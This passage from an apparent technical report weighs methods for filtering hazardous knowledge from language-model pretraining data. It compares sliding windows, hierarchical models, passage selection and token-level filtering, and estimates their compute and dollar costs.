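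A hazard judge falls somewhere between the embedding model and the reranker. It is instructed to look for hazardous knowledge, but this is a broad category rather than a particular fact. A dangerous procedure may share no words with the instructions and may look much like the harmless procedures around it. The judge has to assess what each passage would enable someone to do, and one relevant paragraph among hundreds may not stand out.

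Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a similar difference between explicit and implicit harm. On single offensive sentences, Qwen2.5's recall was 87% when the offense was explicit and 59% when it was implicit. Technical text seldom contains explicit signs that it is dangerous, so it is probably closer to the implicit cases.

A developer could make the judge's task more like retrieval by replacing one general question with a list of specific ones, each about a particular kind of material or procedure. Like a word search, this would work best for hazards the developer had thought to list.

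## What do sliding windows recover, and what do they cost?

A sliding window lets a classifier with a short context window process a document of any length. The classifier scores one stretch of text after another until the end of the document. This raises coverage to 100%, but the extra windows require more computation and produce more false alarms, and the classifier never scores two distant passages together.

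### How the windows fit together

Two numbers define the procedure: the window length *W* and the stride *S*, which is the distance between the starts of successive windows. The windows start at tokens 0, *S*, 2*S* and so on, until one reaches the end of the document. A document of *L* tokens that is too long for one window needs

⌈(*L* − *W*)/*S*⌉ + 1

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the stride is shorter than the window, neighboring windows overlap by *W* − *S* tokens.

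Because the windows overlap, any passage of up to *W* − *S* tokens falls entirely inside at least one of them. The last window that starts at or before the passage starts fewer than *S* tokens before it, so more than *W* − *S* of the window's tokens remain when the passage begins. *Progressive Temporal Window Widening* (2016) proves a special case for data streams, where every interval of length up to *b* falls inside at least one window if the windows have length 2*b* and overlap by half.

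Without overlap, a window boundary can cut even a two-token phrase. With 512-token windows laid end to end, a boundary cuts 39% of 200-token passages placed at random. An overlap of 128 tokens reduces this to 18%. When a passage is cut, some window still contains at least half of it. With overlap, this minimum rises to half the combined length of the passage and the overlap, which is 164 tokens for a 200-token passage and a 128-token overlap.

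Overlap makes the classifier read some tokens twice. In a long document, the number of tokens it processes grows by a factor of *W*/*S*. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) gives the same rule as 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the overlap as a share of the window, so an overlap of 20% means 25% more chunks. A longer window makes the guarantee much cheaper:

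| Longest passage guaranteed whole | Tokens processed, *W* = 512 | Tokens processed, *W* = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 1.33 times the document | 1.02 times |
| 256 tokens | 2 times | 1.03 times |
| 450 tokens, about a page | 8.3 times | 1.06 times |

It's less clear how much overlap helps in practice. A survey, *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025), recommends overlap for tasks that need continuity across chunk boundaries. But *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* tested overlaps of 10% to 20% and found no measurable difference in the answers. Its pipeline split text at sentence ends, and the text near a boundary rarely changed what the search step retrieved.

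*Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) tested overlap in a search system that encodes long documents in chunks of 1,024 tokens. In one test, the system had to find the long document that contained a particular code. It scored 90.0 out of 100 without overlap, 46.7 with an overlap of 256 tokens and 94.0 with 512. Split passages can't have caused the drop at 256, because overlap makes them rarer. The cause may be the way the system combined its chunks. An overlap of 512 tokens doubles the number of chunks, and the full set of tests took 80 minutes instead of 43.

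Overlap can also help with text close to a window's edge, where the classifier lacks the sentences before or after. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026), which divides very long documents into topics, keeps an overlap of about 10% to avoid unstable predictions there. A small overlap is therefore a useful precaution for a hazard filter, and it adds little computation. If the procedures the filter looks for run to a page or more, lengthening the window takes less computation than adding overlap.

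### Short windows or long ones

For the 17,000-token PDF, with windows of 512 tokens and a stride of 384, the formula gives ⌈16,488/384⌉ + 1 = 44 windows. Together they contain about 22,500 tokens, or 1.3 times the document's length. With windows of 8,192 tokens and no overlap, three are enough, and the third holds only the last 616 tokens.

With full attention, the 44 short windows need about 11.5 million comparisons between tokens in each layer, and the three long ones need 135 million, nearly 12 times as many. The gap in total computation is much smaller because most of an encoder's other work depends only on the number of tokens. In an encoder the size of BERT-Large, with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the long windows take about 1.6 times as many operations as the short ones. If two-thirds of the layers use local attention, as in ModernBERT, the totals are almost equal, because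 processing some tokens twice in the short windows takes about as much computation as the remaining long-range attention in the long ones.

| For a 17,000-token document | *W* = 512, *S* = 384 | *W* = 8,192, no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 44 | 3 |
| Comparisons per layer, full attention | 11.5 million | 135 million |
| Total operations, full attention | 14.7 trillion | 23.5 trillion |
| Total operations, mostly local attention | 14.2 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
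| Chance that a boundary cuts a 450-token page | 84% | 5% |
| Largest share of a window that the page can fill | 88% | 5% |

Computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer short windows, and dilution is a stronger one. Even when a boundary cuts the page, one short window contains at least 289 of the page's 450 tokens, and they fill over half of that window. In a long window, about 7,700 tokens of other text surround the same page.

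Scoring a whole document does not help much if the classifier can't detect the kinds of harm in it. Mendu and colleagues tested the Perspective API, a tool for scoring the toxicity of online comments, on their 491 expert-labeled web pages. They split each page into 500-character chunks, took the highest score and tuned the threshold. Precision was 0.80, but recall was only 0.51, well below the GPT-4 Omni judge's 0.79. Recall was low partly because the tool's developers had trained it mainly on hate, sexual content and bias, and the pages covered more kinds of harm.

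### False alarms grow with length

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, its errors are independent, and the filter removes a document if any window is flagged. A harmless document with *n* windows then has a probability of 1 − 0.99^*n* of being removed. With 44 windows, as in the 17,000-token PDF, the probability is 36%.

| Harmless document | Windows, *W* = 512, *S* = 384 | Wrongly removed | Windows, *W* = 8,192 | Wrongly removed |
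|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs, median | 4 | 4% | 1 | 1% |
| Scientific paper | 21 | 19% | 1 | 1% |
| FinePDFs, 95th percentile | 44 | 36% | 3 | 3% |
| Car manual | 175 | 83% | 9 | 9% |
| Doctoral thesis | 235 | 91% | 11 | 10% |

The table assumes the same error rate for both window lengths, which may bias the comparison against short windows because a long window contains more text that could trigger an error. Overlap also increases the number of windows. Without it, the 17,000-token PDF would have 34 short windows and a 29% chance of removal.

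Real errors are correlated, so 36% is too high. Neighboring windows share tokens, and all the windows in a document share a subject, a vocabulary and usually an author. A classifier that wrongly flags one page of a vaccine thesis will probably make the same mistake on 30 others, while it may flag nothing in a thesis on medieval trade. If the errors in each document always occurred together, the rate would be 1% at any length, so the true figure for the 44 windows should lie between 1% and 36%. Correlation also concentrates the false alarms in certain kinds of document. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that reported on harm without promoting it. A hazard filter would probably remove much legitimate work on the subjects closest to the hazard.

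The threshold has to account for document length. This problem predates neural encoders. *Mistake-Driven Learning in Text Categorization* warns that when a classifier adds up word weights, a document may pass the threshold merely because it is long. If errors were independent across windows, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% for a document with 44 windows would require an error rate of about 0.02% per window, and a thesis would require 0.004%. Real errors are correlated, so those limits are stricter than necessary. A developer can instead run the filter on harmless documents of different lengths and set a threshold for each length range. However, a higher threshold for long documents lowers recall on them, so the filter will miss some of the hazardous passages that the windows had exposed to it. O'Brien and colleagues used a single low threshold for every chunk, which makes their filter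 more likely to remove long documents.

A false alarm does less damage if the filter removes only the flagged window. In the example with independent errors, removing whole documents would discard 36% of harmless PDFs of this length, while removing only the flagged windows would discard about 1% of their text. But a hazardous procedure may extend into windows that the classifier scored as harmless. Rathi and Radford found that models can learn effectively from short stretches of text within documents, so a model could still learn from the part that remains.

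### The cost of scoring a whole corpus

O'Brien and colleagues report that one training run for their 6.9-billion-parameter model took 3.14 × 10²² operations. The most thorough version of their filter applied both the word search and ModernBERT to all the training data. Its work on graphics processors (GPUs), which excludes the word search, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training run.

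| Job | Operations | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, labels and other preparation | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Writing synthetic training documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Scoring the main pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Scoring the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |

About 70% of this compute went into building the classifier, which a developer does once. The scoring took little compute because ModernBERT processed only the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the word search had flagged. If those documents were typical, scoring every pretraining document would take 6.92 × 10¹⁹ / 0.0842, or about 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 2.6% of the compute used in the training run.

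The true figure is probably lower, because longer documents are more likely to match the word search and be escalated. It can also be estimated from the size of the classifier. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so scoring 500 billion tokens with ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1.3% of the training run. If O'Brien and colleagues counted in the same way, the escalated documents were about twice the average length and held about 18% of the tokens. A range of 1.3% to 2.6% seems reasonable without overlap between windows, and a 25% overlap would raise that to 1.7% to 3.5%.

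*DataOrchestra*, the quality filter that works on chunks of 1,024 tokens, supports this range. Deciding which chunks to drop from a 40-billion-token sample took 5.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At that rate, 500 billion tokens would take 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 2.1% of the computation used in O'Brien and colleagues' training run. The full pipeline, which also rewrites chunks to clean and expand them, took 15 times as much computation as the drop decisions alone.

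The share falls as the trained model grows, because the classifier can stay the same size. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the percentages for scoring every document would be about a tenth as large.

A developer who budgets from the operation count alone may underestimate how long a filter takes. O'Brien and colleagues report that their end-to-end filtering run occupied 80 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the roughly 15,600 that one training run took. At the speed of the training run, the filter's 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations would have needed only about 130 GPU-hours. The GPUs must have been idle or inefficient for much of the time, perhaps while CPUs searched for words or prepared the text. Better engineering could recover most of that time.

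Other projects show that scoring an entire corpus is practical. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) scored 322 million educational web documents with a fine-tuned version of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They split every document into 512-token chunks and averaged the scores. The job took about 72 hours on 32 H200 GPUs, or roughly 2,300 GPU-hours, and each GPU processed about 40 documents a second. Their model has ten times as many parameters as ModernBERT-Large, so a hazard filter of the same design could run on a much smaller encoder with less compute.

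In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran Maini and colleagues' safety classifier on about 500 million documents (500 billion tokens). The documents it rated harmful contained 5.5% of the tokens. The classifier looks for harm in general, so the share with weapons-related knowledge would be different.

Simple rules are still much cheaper. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filtering a large pool of web pages by address, language and rough signs of quality for about $11,300. By contrast, *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that selecting and testing data took 6,800 GPU-hours, 15% of the combined total for data work and training. Developers already spend that much compute on data that makes a model more capable, so an extra 1% to 3% for safety would be reasonable.

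### The price of a language-model judge

A language-model judge can read the same corpus but costs much more. In late November 2026, Google Cloud listed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, at $0.25 per million input tokens, and at half that for batch jobs, which don't return results immediately.

The bill depends on how many tokens Garrod and colleagues' 322 million documents contain. The documents come from a version of FineWeb-Edu with further duplicates removed, so the 1.3 trillion tokens that *The FineWeb Datasets* gives for the original is an upper limit. If the documents are as long as those in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus, which average about 1,220 tokens, the total is 393 billion. The table uses both figures and assumes that a GPU-hour costs $4:

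| Scorer | 393 billion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Garrod and colleagues' own model, 2,300 GPU-hours | $9,200 | $9,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, batch | $49,000 | $163,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, batch | $59,000 | $195,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, standard price | $1.2 million | $3.9 million |

The first row is the same in both columns because it gives the price of the actual run. The judges' prices cover only the documents, not the answers. A ten-token answer per document would add about $2,400 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If the judge wrote 200 tokens of reasoning first, the answers would cost about $48,000, because output tokens are six times as expensive as input tokens.

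Sliding windows suit judges less well than encoders, because the developer has to resend the instructions with every window. If the instructions are 500 tokens long and each window holds 512 tokens of text, the input nearly doubles. Where it applies, Google's 90% discount on repeated text could offset most of the added cost. A judge with a context window of a million tokens could instead read nearly any document whole, but it could then overlook passages again.

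These sums are large compared with the cost of training a small model. At $4 an hour, O'Brien and colleagues' training run would cost about $63,000, and running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on all 550 billion training tokens would cost $69,000. If the cheap word search runs first and passes on only 18% of the pretraining tokens, running Flash-Lite on those would cost about $11,000.

### What label does a chunk deserve?

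The cheapest way to use a judge is to have it label training examples for a smaller classifier. Most existing labels apply to whole documents, so a developer who trains on chunks may be tempted to give every chunk its document's label. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) does this in one experiment. The researchers split abstracts into pieces of up to 800 characters, gave each piece used as an example its abstract's class, and told the model that it was reading a fragment.

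An abstract is usually about one thing, so if each window takes the label of its abstract, most of the labels should be right. In a 17,000-token document with one hazardous 450-token page, that page touches only two or three of the 44 windows, so at least 41 harmless windows would be labeled "hazardous."

The only mislabeled windows are harmless ones from hazardous documents, which are labeled hazardous. Suppose half of the training documents are hazardous and each of those has one hazardous page. An ordinary window, such as a description of routine laboratory work, is then labeled hazardous nearly half of the time. The classifier can do no better than score all such windows at about 0.5, and a low threshold would flag every one. If hazardous documents share a subject, the classifier also learns to flag harmless text on that subject.

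*PreCog* (2017) measured this kind of noise in Amazon product reviews. The researchers divided the reviews into segments by topic and had people judge whether each of 500 segments was helpful. The label of the whole review matched the human judgment 69.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on review labels matched it slightly more often, 71.1% of the time. The researchers conclude that training can tolerate such noise. However, a review is much shorter and more uniform than a thesis, and 30% wrong labels is a milder problem than 93%.

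One remedy uses the noisy classifier to clean its own labels. *Text segmentation on multilabel documents* (2019) trains a model on the document labels, uses it to pick out the segments that seem to belong to each class, and retrains it on those segments. The segments become more precise with each repetition. The method depends on the first model finding roughly the right passages, which is doubtful when only 2 or 3 windows in 44 are relevant.

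A longer window also helps because an average cleaned paper fits into a single 8,192-token window, so the document and the chunk have the same label. Theses and manuals remain difficult because the classifier must score a chunk from the middle of a chapter after learning mostly from whole papers. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* avoids a similar mismatch by cutting its longest training documents into the same windows it uses at inference.

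The most direct solution is to have a judge label the chunks themselves. Labeling 200,000 chunks of 512 tokens, with 500 tokens of instructions each, would take about 200 million input tokens. At current prices, that costs around $25 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $600 with Gemini 4 Neon. Garrod and colleagues took this approach for educational quality. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of excerpts of at most 512 tokens, the same length that the trained model would later score. The trained model agreed with the judge on 91.7% of new pairs. In a test with a smaller model, using more than 200,000 pairs brought almost no further improvement. Hazards are rarer than good teaching material, so a developer would have to choose the chunks carefully to include enough hazardous ones.

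### What no window can see

A judge sees only the chunk it labels, so even a perfect label describes that chunk in isolation. Some hazards arise only when a reader combines distant passages. For example, a baking thesis might list the flours in chapter 2, define "mixture B" in chapter 4 and give the oven temperature in chapter 7, so that no single chapter contains the whole recipe. The overlap guarantee covers two passages only if the span from the start of the first to the end of the second fits within *W* − *S* tokens. At 450 tokens a page, passages 20 pages apart are separated by 9,000 tokens, which is too many even for an 8,192-token window.

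McIntosh and Curran's results on molecular interactions suggest that this is a realistic concern for scientific text. A classifier may still flag a window that contains only part of a procedure, since it can detect suspicious content without fully interpreting the passage. It is most likely to miss hazards in which every part looks ordinary on its own.

Missing context causes false alarms too. A paragraph that describes a dangerous reaction may belong to a safety manual, an accident report or a court judgment, and the sentence that makes this clear may be 50 pages earlier. HarmFormer confused reporting with promotion even though it received the opening of each page, where the nature of the page is usually clearest. A window from the middle of a document gives the classifier less context than the opening does.

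*eTracer* (2026) shows both effects in a related task. The system searches retrieved documents for sentences that support or contradict a claim. When the documents don't fit in its window, it splits them into groups and processes each separately. This hurts performance most when confirming a claim requires combining several pieces of partial evidence, and the system also can't contrast supporting and contradicting sentences in different groups. But the damage was limited. With a much smaller window, its F1 for finding contradictions was still 87.6, compared with 70.0 for a version that compared sentences only in pairs. The splits fell between documents, so cutting through the middle of a thesis could do more harm.

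Developers of search engines have tried to give each chunk some of the missing context. In contextual chunking, a language model adds a short note on how the chunk fits into the document. In late chunking, the encoder reads a longer text first and then divides its token representations into chunks, which takes more memory. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026) found that neither method was often significantly better at search than plain chunking. A hazard filter might benefit more, because a note such as "from a chapter on accident prevention" bears directly on whether a passage is harmful, while search often requires only that the subject match. But writing a note for every chunk would take at least as much compute as having a judge read the corpus. Keeping the plain chunks and training a second model to combine the classifier's results for each would take less.

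## Do hierarchical models, passage selection or token-level scoring do better?

With a sliding window, a classifier scores each chunk separately, and a simple rule, such as taking the highest score, turns the scores into a decision. Hierarchical models replace that rule with a second network that processes the results for all the chunks together. Passage selection picks out the passages most likely to be hazardous and classifies only those. Token-level scoring labels every token, so a filter can remove a passage and keep the rest of the document.

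No published study appears to have compared these methods on hazardous documents. In tests with other labels, hierarchical models roughly match long-window encoders, and passage selection has often done no better than adding random sentences. Token-level scoring has the strongest results, but they come from experiments with medical text on web pages.

### Hierarchical models

*Hierarchical Transformers for Long Document Classification* (Pappagari, Żelasko and colleagues, 2019) describes ToBERT, an early hierarchical model built mainly for transcripts of phone calls. ToBERT cuts a text into 200-token segments that start 50 tokens apart, and BERT turns each segment into a vector. A small two-layer transformer then processes the vectors as it would tokens, and a final step computes the class.

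The second network adds very little computation. A 17,000-token document has 337 segments, so each layer of the second network makes about 114,000 comparisons, while each layer of BERT makes 13.5 million. The overlap between segments adds much more, because BERT processes almost every token four times.

ToBERT's largest gain was on a set of ten-minute phone conversations that covered 40 topics. Nearly all the conversations were over 1,000 words long. Averaging BERT's predictions for the segments classified 88.5% of the conversations correctly. ToBERT reached 94.2% when it combined the same predictions and 95.5% when it combined the segments' vectors, with the latter making about 60% fewer errors than averaging. On newsgroup posts, which are much shorter, ToBERT gained only one percentage point over averaging.

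The design of the second network strongly affects accuracy. When Pappagari and colleagues replaced the small transformer with a recurrent network, which reads the vectors one after another, accuracy on the phone conversations fell from 95.5% to 82.3%, which is worse than simple averaging.

Dai and colleagues tested a similar model on medical records and court cases. Its second network ends with max-pooling, which takes each number in the document's vector from the segment where it is highest. This can preserve a strong signal from one segment that averaging would dilute.

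With 4,096 tokens of input, the hierarchical model had an F1 of 69.5 on medical records, compared with 68.2 for Longformer. On court cases, they scored 81.1 and 81.0. Raising the hierarchical model's limit to 8,192 tokens increased its score on medical records to 70.1. With a larger encoder trained on biomedical text, the same change added only 0.1 points, from 71.0 to 71.1. These small gains are weak evidence of how much a higher limit would help with theses, because the records averaged 2,737 tokens and most probably fit within the lower limit.

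Hierarchical models also need more tuning. On medical records, performance began to fall when segments were longer than 128 tokens, but longer segments worked better on court cases. Repeating the last quarter of each segment at the start of the next helped. Splitting at paragraph breaks instead of into equal segments did not improve results on court cases and made them substantially worse on medical records. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with Longformer unless a developer plans to tune extensively. However, the hierarchical model needed less memory (12.2 gigabytes against 19.4 in one comparison) and extends more easily to longer texts. A corpus filter has to handle papers, manuals and court records with one setting, so a segment length that suits one may be wrong for another.

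Park and colleagues found less benefit from ToBERT. On their joined book summaries, it scored 57.1, compared with 52.2 for BERT reading only the opening. On European Union laws, it scored 67.6 to BERT's 73.1, and 67.3 to BERT's 70.5 when the sections were in reverse order. ToBERT took 1.7 times as long as BERT to classify news articles that averaged 744 tokens, and this ratio would be much higher for a thesis.

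In principle, a hierarchical model, unlike a sliding window, can connect a list of materials in chapter 2 with a temperature in chapter 7. But its second network receives only one vector per segment, which may not retain a quantity or the definition of "mixture B." The labels in these tests seldom required such connections. When Dai and colleagues cut Longformer's local attention from 512 tokens to 32, its F1 on medical records fell only from 68.5 to 67.9, and it ran almost three times as fast. A diagnosis is often recognizable from a line or two, so this result does not show how well either model would detect a procedure spread over several chapters.

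### Learning which chunks matter

Before training the second network, Pappagari and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on single segments and gave each segment the label of its whole document. This works for a conversation about one topic, but it mislabels most segments of a long document with only one hazardous page.

Multiple-instance learning is a way to train chunk scores from document labels without assuming that every chunk deserves the label. It treats a document as a collection of chunks and assumes that a hazardous document has at least one hazardous chunk and a harmless document has none. In the simplest version, the classifier scores every chunk, and the document's score is the highest of them:

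document score = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*).

Training then adjusts the model only through the highest-scoring chunk, lowering that chunk's score if the document is harmless and raising it if the document is hazardous. A 44-window document with one hazardous page therefore no longer supplies 41 or more wrong labels.

The weakness of training on document labels is that they do not show which chunk is hazardous. If hazardous papers usually name their subject on the first page, a classifier can get nearly every training label right from first pages alone and may never learn to recognize a hazardous procedure. It would then miss a procedure in a thesis with an ordinary opening. Adding harmless documents on the same subjects to the training set would help, because their first pages would look similar and the classifier would have to rely on more informative text.

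A softer version lets every chunk contribute, but in different amounts. Abdaoui and Dutta split a document into sentences and used an existing encoder to turn each one into a vector, *sᵢ*. A small network computes a weight for each sentence, and the document's vector is the weighted sum:

*v* = *α*₁*s*₁ + *α*₂*s*₂ + … + *αₜsₜ*, where *αᵢ* = exp(*uᵢ* · *c*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*uⱼ* · *c*).

Here *uᵢ* is a transformed copy of the sentence's vector, and *c* is a vector the model learns in training to represent what to look for. The weights add up to 1. Since the model computes one weight per sentence and never compares sentences with each other, the computation in this step grows only in proportion to the document's length.

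On documents longer than 512 tokens, the method was about as accurate as Longformer when the researchers trained all of each model. It was more accurate when they froze the encoders, which means that they left the encoders' weights unchanged and trained only the layers on top:

| Model | Film reviews | News topics | Newsgroup topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, fully trained | 95.4 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
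| Sentence attention, fully trained | 95.8 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Longformer, frozen | 91.2 | 82.3 | 77.7 |
| Sentence attention, frozen | 93.1 | 83.9 | 79.9 |

Freezing the encoder lowers accuracy but saves a lot of time. On film reviews, sentence attention took 35 minutes to train with a frozen encoder and nearly 16 hours with full training. A developer could store the sentence vectors for a corpus and train a new hazard classifier on them whenever the definition of a hazard changes, without running the encoder again.

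Dilution is still possible. At 25 tokens per sentence, a 17,000-token document has 680 sentences, and a hazardous page has 18. For the page to get half of the total weight, each of its sentences needs about 37 times the weight of an ordinary one. Because the weights are exponential, a difference of 3.6 in *uᵢ* · *c* is enough. A bigger problem is that the encoder processes each sentence alone, so "heat the mixture for two hours" gets the same vector in a cookbook as in a weapons manual.

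Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are scarce and concern other tasks. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) used ModernBERT to place political texts on scales such as left to right. Labeling small units of text and adding up the labels gave rank correlations 5 to 8 points higher than predicting the position directly. When the researchers varied the chunk size from one sentence to about 300, predicting a score for each sentence did about as well on the left–right scale as adding up labels. This favors small chunks, but a text's political position is close to an average over its sentences, while one page can make a document hazardous.

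*Skim-Aware Contrastive Learning for Efficient Document Representation* (2025) uses averaging for legal and medical documents. It trains a hierarchical model by holding out one chunk and having a classifier judge whether that chunk matches the rest of the document. This training favors document vectors that represent what the chunks have in common, which could make a single unusual page harder to detect. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) describes a window scan that needs no additional training but does not compare it with hierarchical or long-window models.

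### Passage selection

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *CogLTX*, start from the assumption that a few key sentences contain all the information a task needs. Their system uses two BERT models, a selector and a classifier. The selector works in several steps:

1. It divides the document into blocks of up to 63 tokens and scores each block for relevance.
2. It puts the highest-scoring blocks together until they fill a 512-token window.
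3. It scores these blocks again, now that it can compare them, and drops the weaker ones.
4. It can repeat the search, using the blocks it has kept to find others related to them.

The classifier then reads only the blocks that remain. A 17,000-token document has 270 blocks, and about eight fit in the window, so the classifier reads 3% of the text. Truncation to 512 tokens would leave the same share, but the selector can choose blocks from anywhere in the document.

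Most classification datasets don't mark which sentences are relevant, so Ding and colleagues label a block relevant if the classifier does clearly worse without it, and train the selector to find similar blocks. In one example, the system had to identify a post about harassment at work as coming from a Christian newsgroup. The selector first chose blocks almost at random, and one of them happened to help. In the next round it found a block with the word "prayers." The first block was then no longer needed and lost its "relevant" label.

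A hazard filter could go wrong in the same way. If a paper's title is enough to predict the label, removing the procedure does not lower the classifier's accuracy, so the system marks the procedure as irrelevant. The selector then learns to select titles, which does not help with a broad manual whose title is harmless.

Passage selection works best when a question guides it. On questions about news articles, CogLTX had an F1 of 70.1, compared with 66.3 for a larger encoder with a sliding window. In document classification, the selector has no question, so it must learn from the labels which passages to select.

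Park and colleagues compared CogLTX with their much simpler method of adding random sentences to the opening, and with a version that chooses the sentences by TextRank, an algorithm that picks out a text's central sentences without any training. The scores and times were:

| Method | EU laws | EU laws, reversed | Joined book summaries | Training time | Classification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
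| Opening only | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening and TextRank sentences | 72.9 | 71.3 | 56.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Opening and random sentences | 73.2 | 71.5 | 56.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CogLTX | 70.1 | 70.8 | 55.9 | 104.5 | 12.5 |

Random sentences scored higher than CogLTX on five of the six collections, though one of those margins was trivial. CogLTX scored higher only on the small set of politically extreme news articles, by 94.8 to 89.2.

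Random selection does well when clues to the label are common throughout a text. Pappagari and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have succeeded in classifying arXiv papers from random blocks of words because a paper usually keeps to one well-defined topic. Random selection is much less suitable when the only clue is a single page. If the filter picks 20 of the 680 sentences in a 17,000-token document at random, it has a 42% chance of including at least one of the 18 sentences on a hazardous page, and one sentence may not look hazardous on its own.

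TextRank has the opposite bias. It gives a high rank to sentences that resemble many others in the document, which favors statements of the main subject over an unusual procedure. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) describes earlier legal work in which researchers summarized a document piece by piece and had a language model classify the final summary. Summaries probably have the same weakness as TextRank, since a summary of a thesis would probably keep the subject and conclusions and leave out quantities and conditions.

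Passage selection limits recall much as truncation does. If the selector finds the hazardous passage in only 80% of hazardous documents, even a perfect classifier cannot raise recall above 80% unless it flags some documents for other reasons.

The main attraction of passage selection is lower cost when the model that classifies the selected text is expensive. *Efficient Zero-Shot Long Document Classification by Reducing Context Through Sentence Ranking* (2025) shortens documents by ranking their sentences, then classifies them using a model without task-specific training. Keeping a tenth of the text would cut the price of running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite over 393 billion tokens from $49,000 to about $4,900. For a hazard filter, the ranking would need to favor sentences that show signs of danger over those most central to the document, which would make the selector itself a hazard classifier.

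### Token-level scoring

A token-level filter can remove two pages of a thesis and leave the rest in the training data. Rathi and Radford tested token-level filtering with medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because their models were too small to show differences in dangerous abilities.

To label individual tokens, they first took an existing language model, Gemma 2 9B, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable idea. One language model described each feature in words, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical, which left 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and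 not just "catheter."

Running this procedure on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used it to label millions of tokens and trained a classifier that needs less compute on them. The classifier combines two 224-million-parameter language models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, so it can use the context on both sides of a token. This matters for a word like "virus," which may refer to medicine or to computers. On web pages, the classifier had an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one based on ModernBERT-Large.

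Token-level scoring takes about as much computation as scoring chunks, because an encoder already computes a representation for every token and labeling each one adds almost no work. At two operations per parameter per token, labeling 500 billion tokens would take at most 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1.4% of the computation in O'Brien and colleagues' training run. However, the filter has to run from early in training. Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through.

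They tried two ways of using the labels. With masking, the model sees the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The effect of filtering was measured by comparing how well models trained on filtered and unfiltered data predicted medical text. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens slowed the learning of medicine about 7,000-fold, meaning a model trained on unfiltered data could have reached the same level with 1/7,000 of the training computation. Removing whole documents slowed it about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

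The gap probably overstates the benefit of token filtering, because the researchers set each classifier's threshold to maximize F1 and did not match the amount of text the two filters removed. A fairer comparison used models with 521 million parameters and many thresholds. For the same damage to medical knowledge, token filtering still did less damage to biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

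*DETER* later compared document and token filters that each removed 20% of the tokens. Its strict document filter caught 99% of the medical documents in a test set, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. In models with about a billion parameters, recovering medical knowledge by retraining took 2.2 times as much medical text after token filtering as after document filtering. The ratio was about nine in Rathi and Radford's largest models. Differences in model size and training may explain part of the gap between these ratios, but a strict document filter also misses fewer medical passages that a token filter would catch. Token filtering was also less selective in *DETER*, raising the models' error measure on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering.

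### What this shows about short passages

Rathi and Radford's token classifier found no medical tokens in about 23% of the documents in their corpus. Medical tokens made up a tenth or less of the text in another 40% of documents, and more than a tenth in the remaining 37%. In the documents that their document classifier flagged, only half of the tokens were medical.

These figures and the weaker effect of document filtering support the concern that a model can learn from a hazardous page in an otherwise harmless thesis.

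The experiments did not vary the position of the medical text or the length of the documents, so they do not show whether the classifier finds a passage as well on page 180 as on page 2. It might, because it reads 1,024 tokens at a time. If it goes through a 17,000-token document in 17 blocks, it treats a late passage much like an early one. But, like any sliding-window classifier, it lacks distant context such as the title.

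Medical words are also easier to recognize than many hazards. In a bread recipe, a token filter might remove "flour" and "yeast" but leave "let it rise for two hours," because those words could also describe a balloon flight. A model trained on the remaining text would learn the times and temperatures without the ingredients. If a dangerous procedure were filtered this way, its usefulness would depend on how much a reader could fill in.

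Token labels may also be hard to obtain, because a developer may not find a suitable set of features for chemical or biological weapons. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained token classifiers by giving every token its document's label, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. Their medical documents were dense with medical text, so most of these labels were correct. If only one page of a 38-page document were hazardous, about 97% of its token labels would be wrong.

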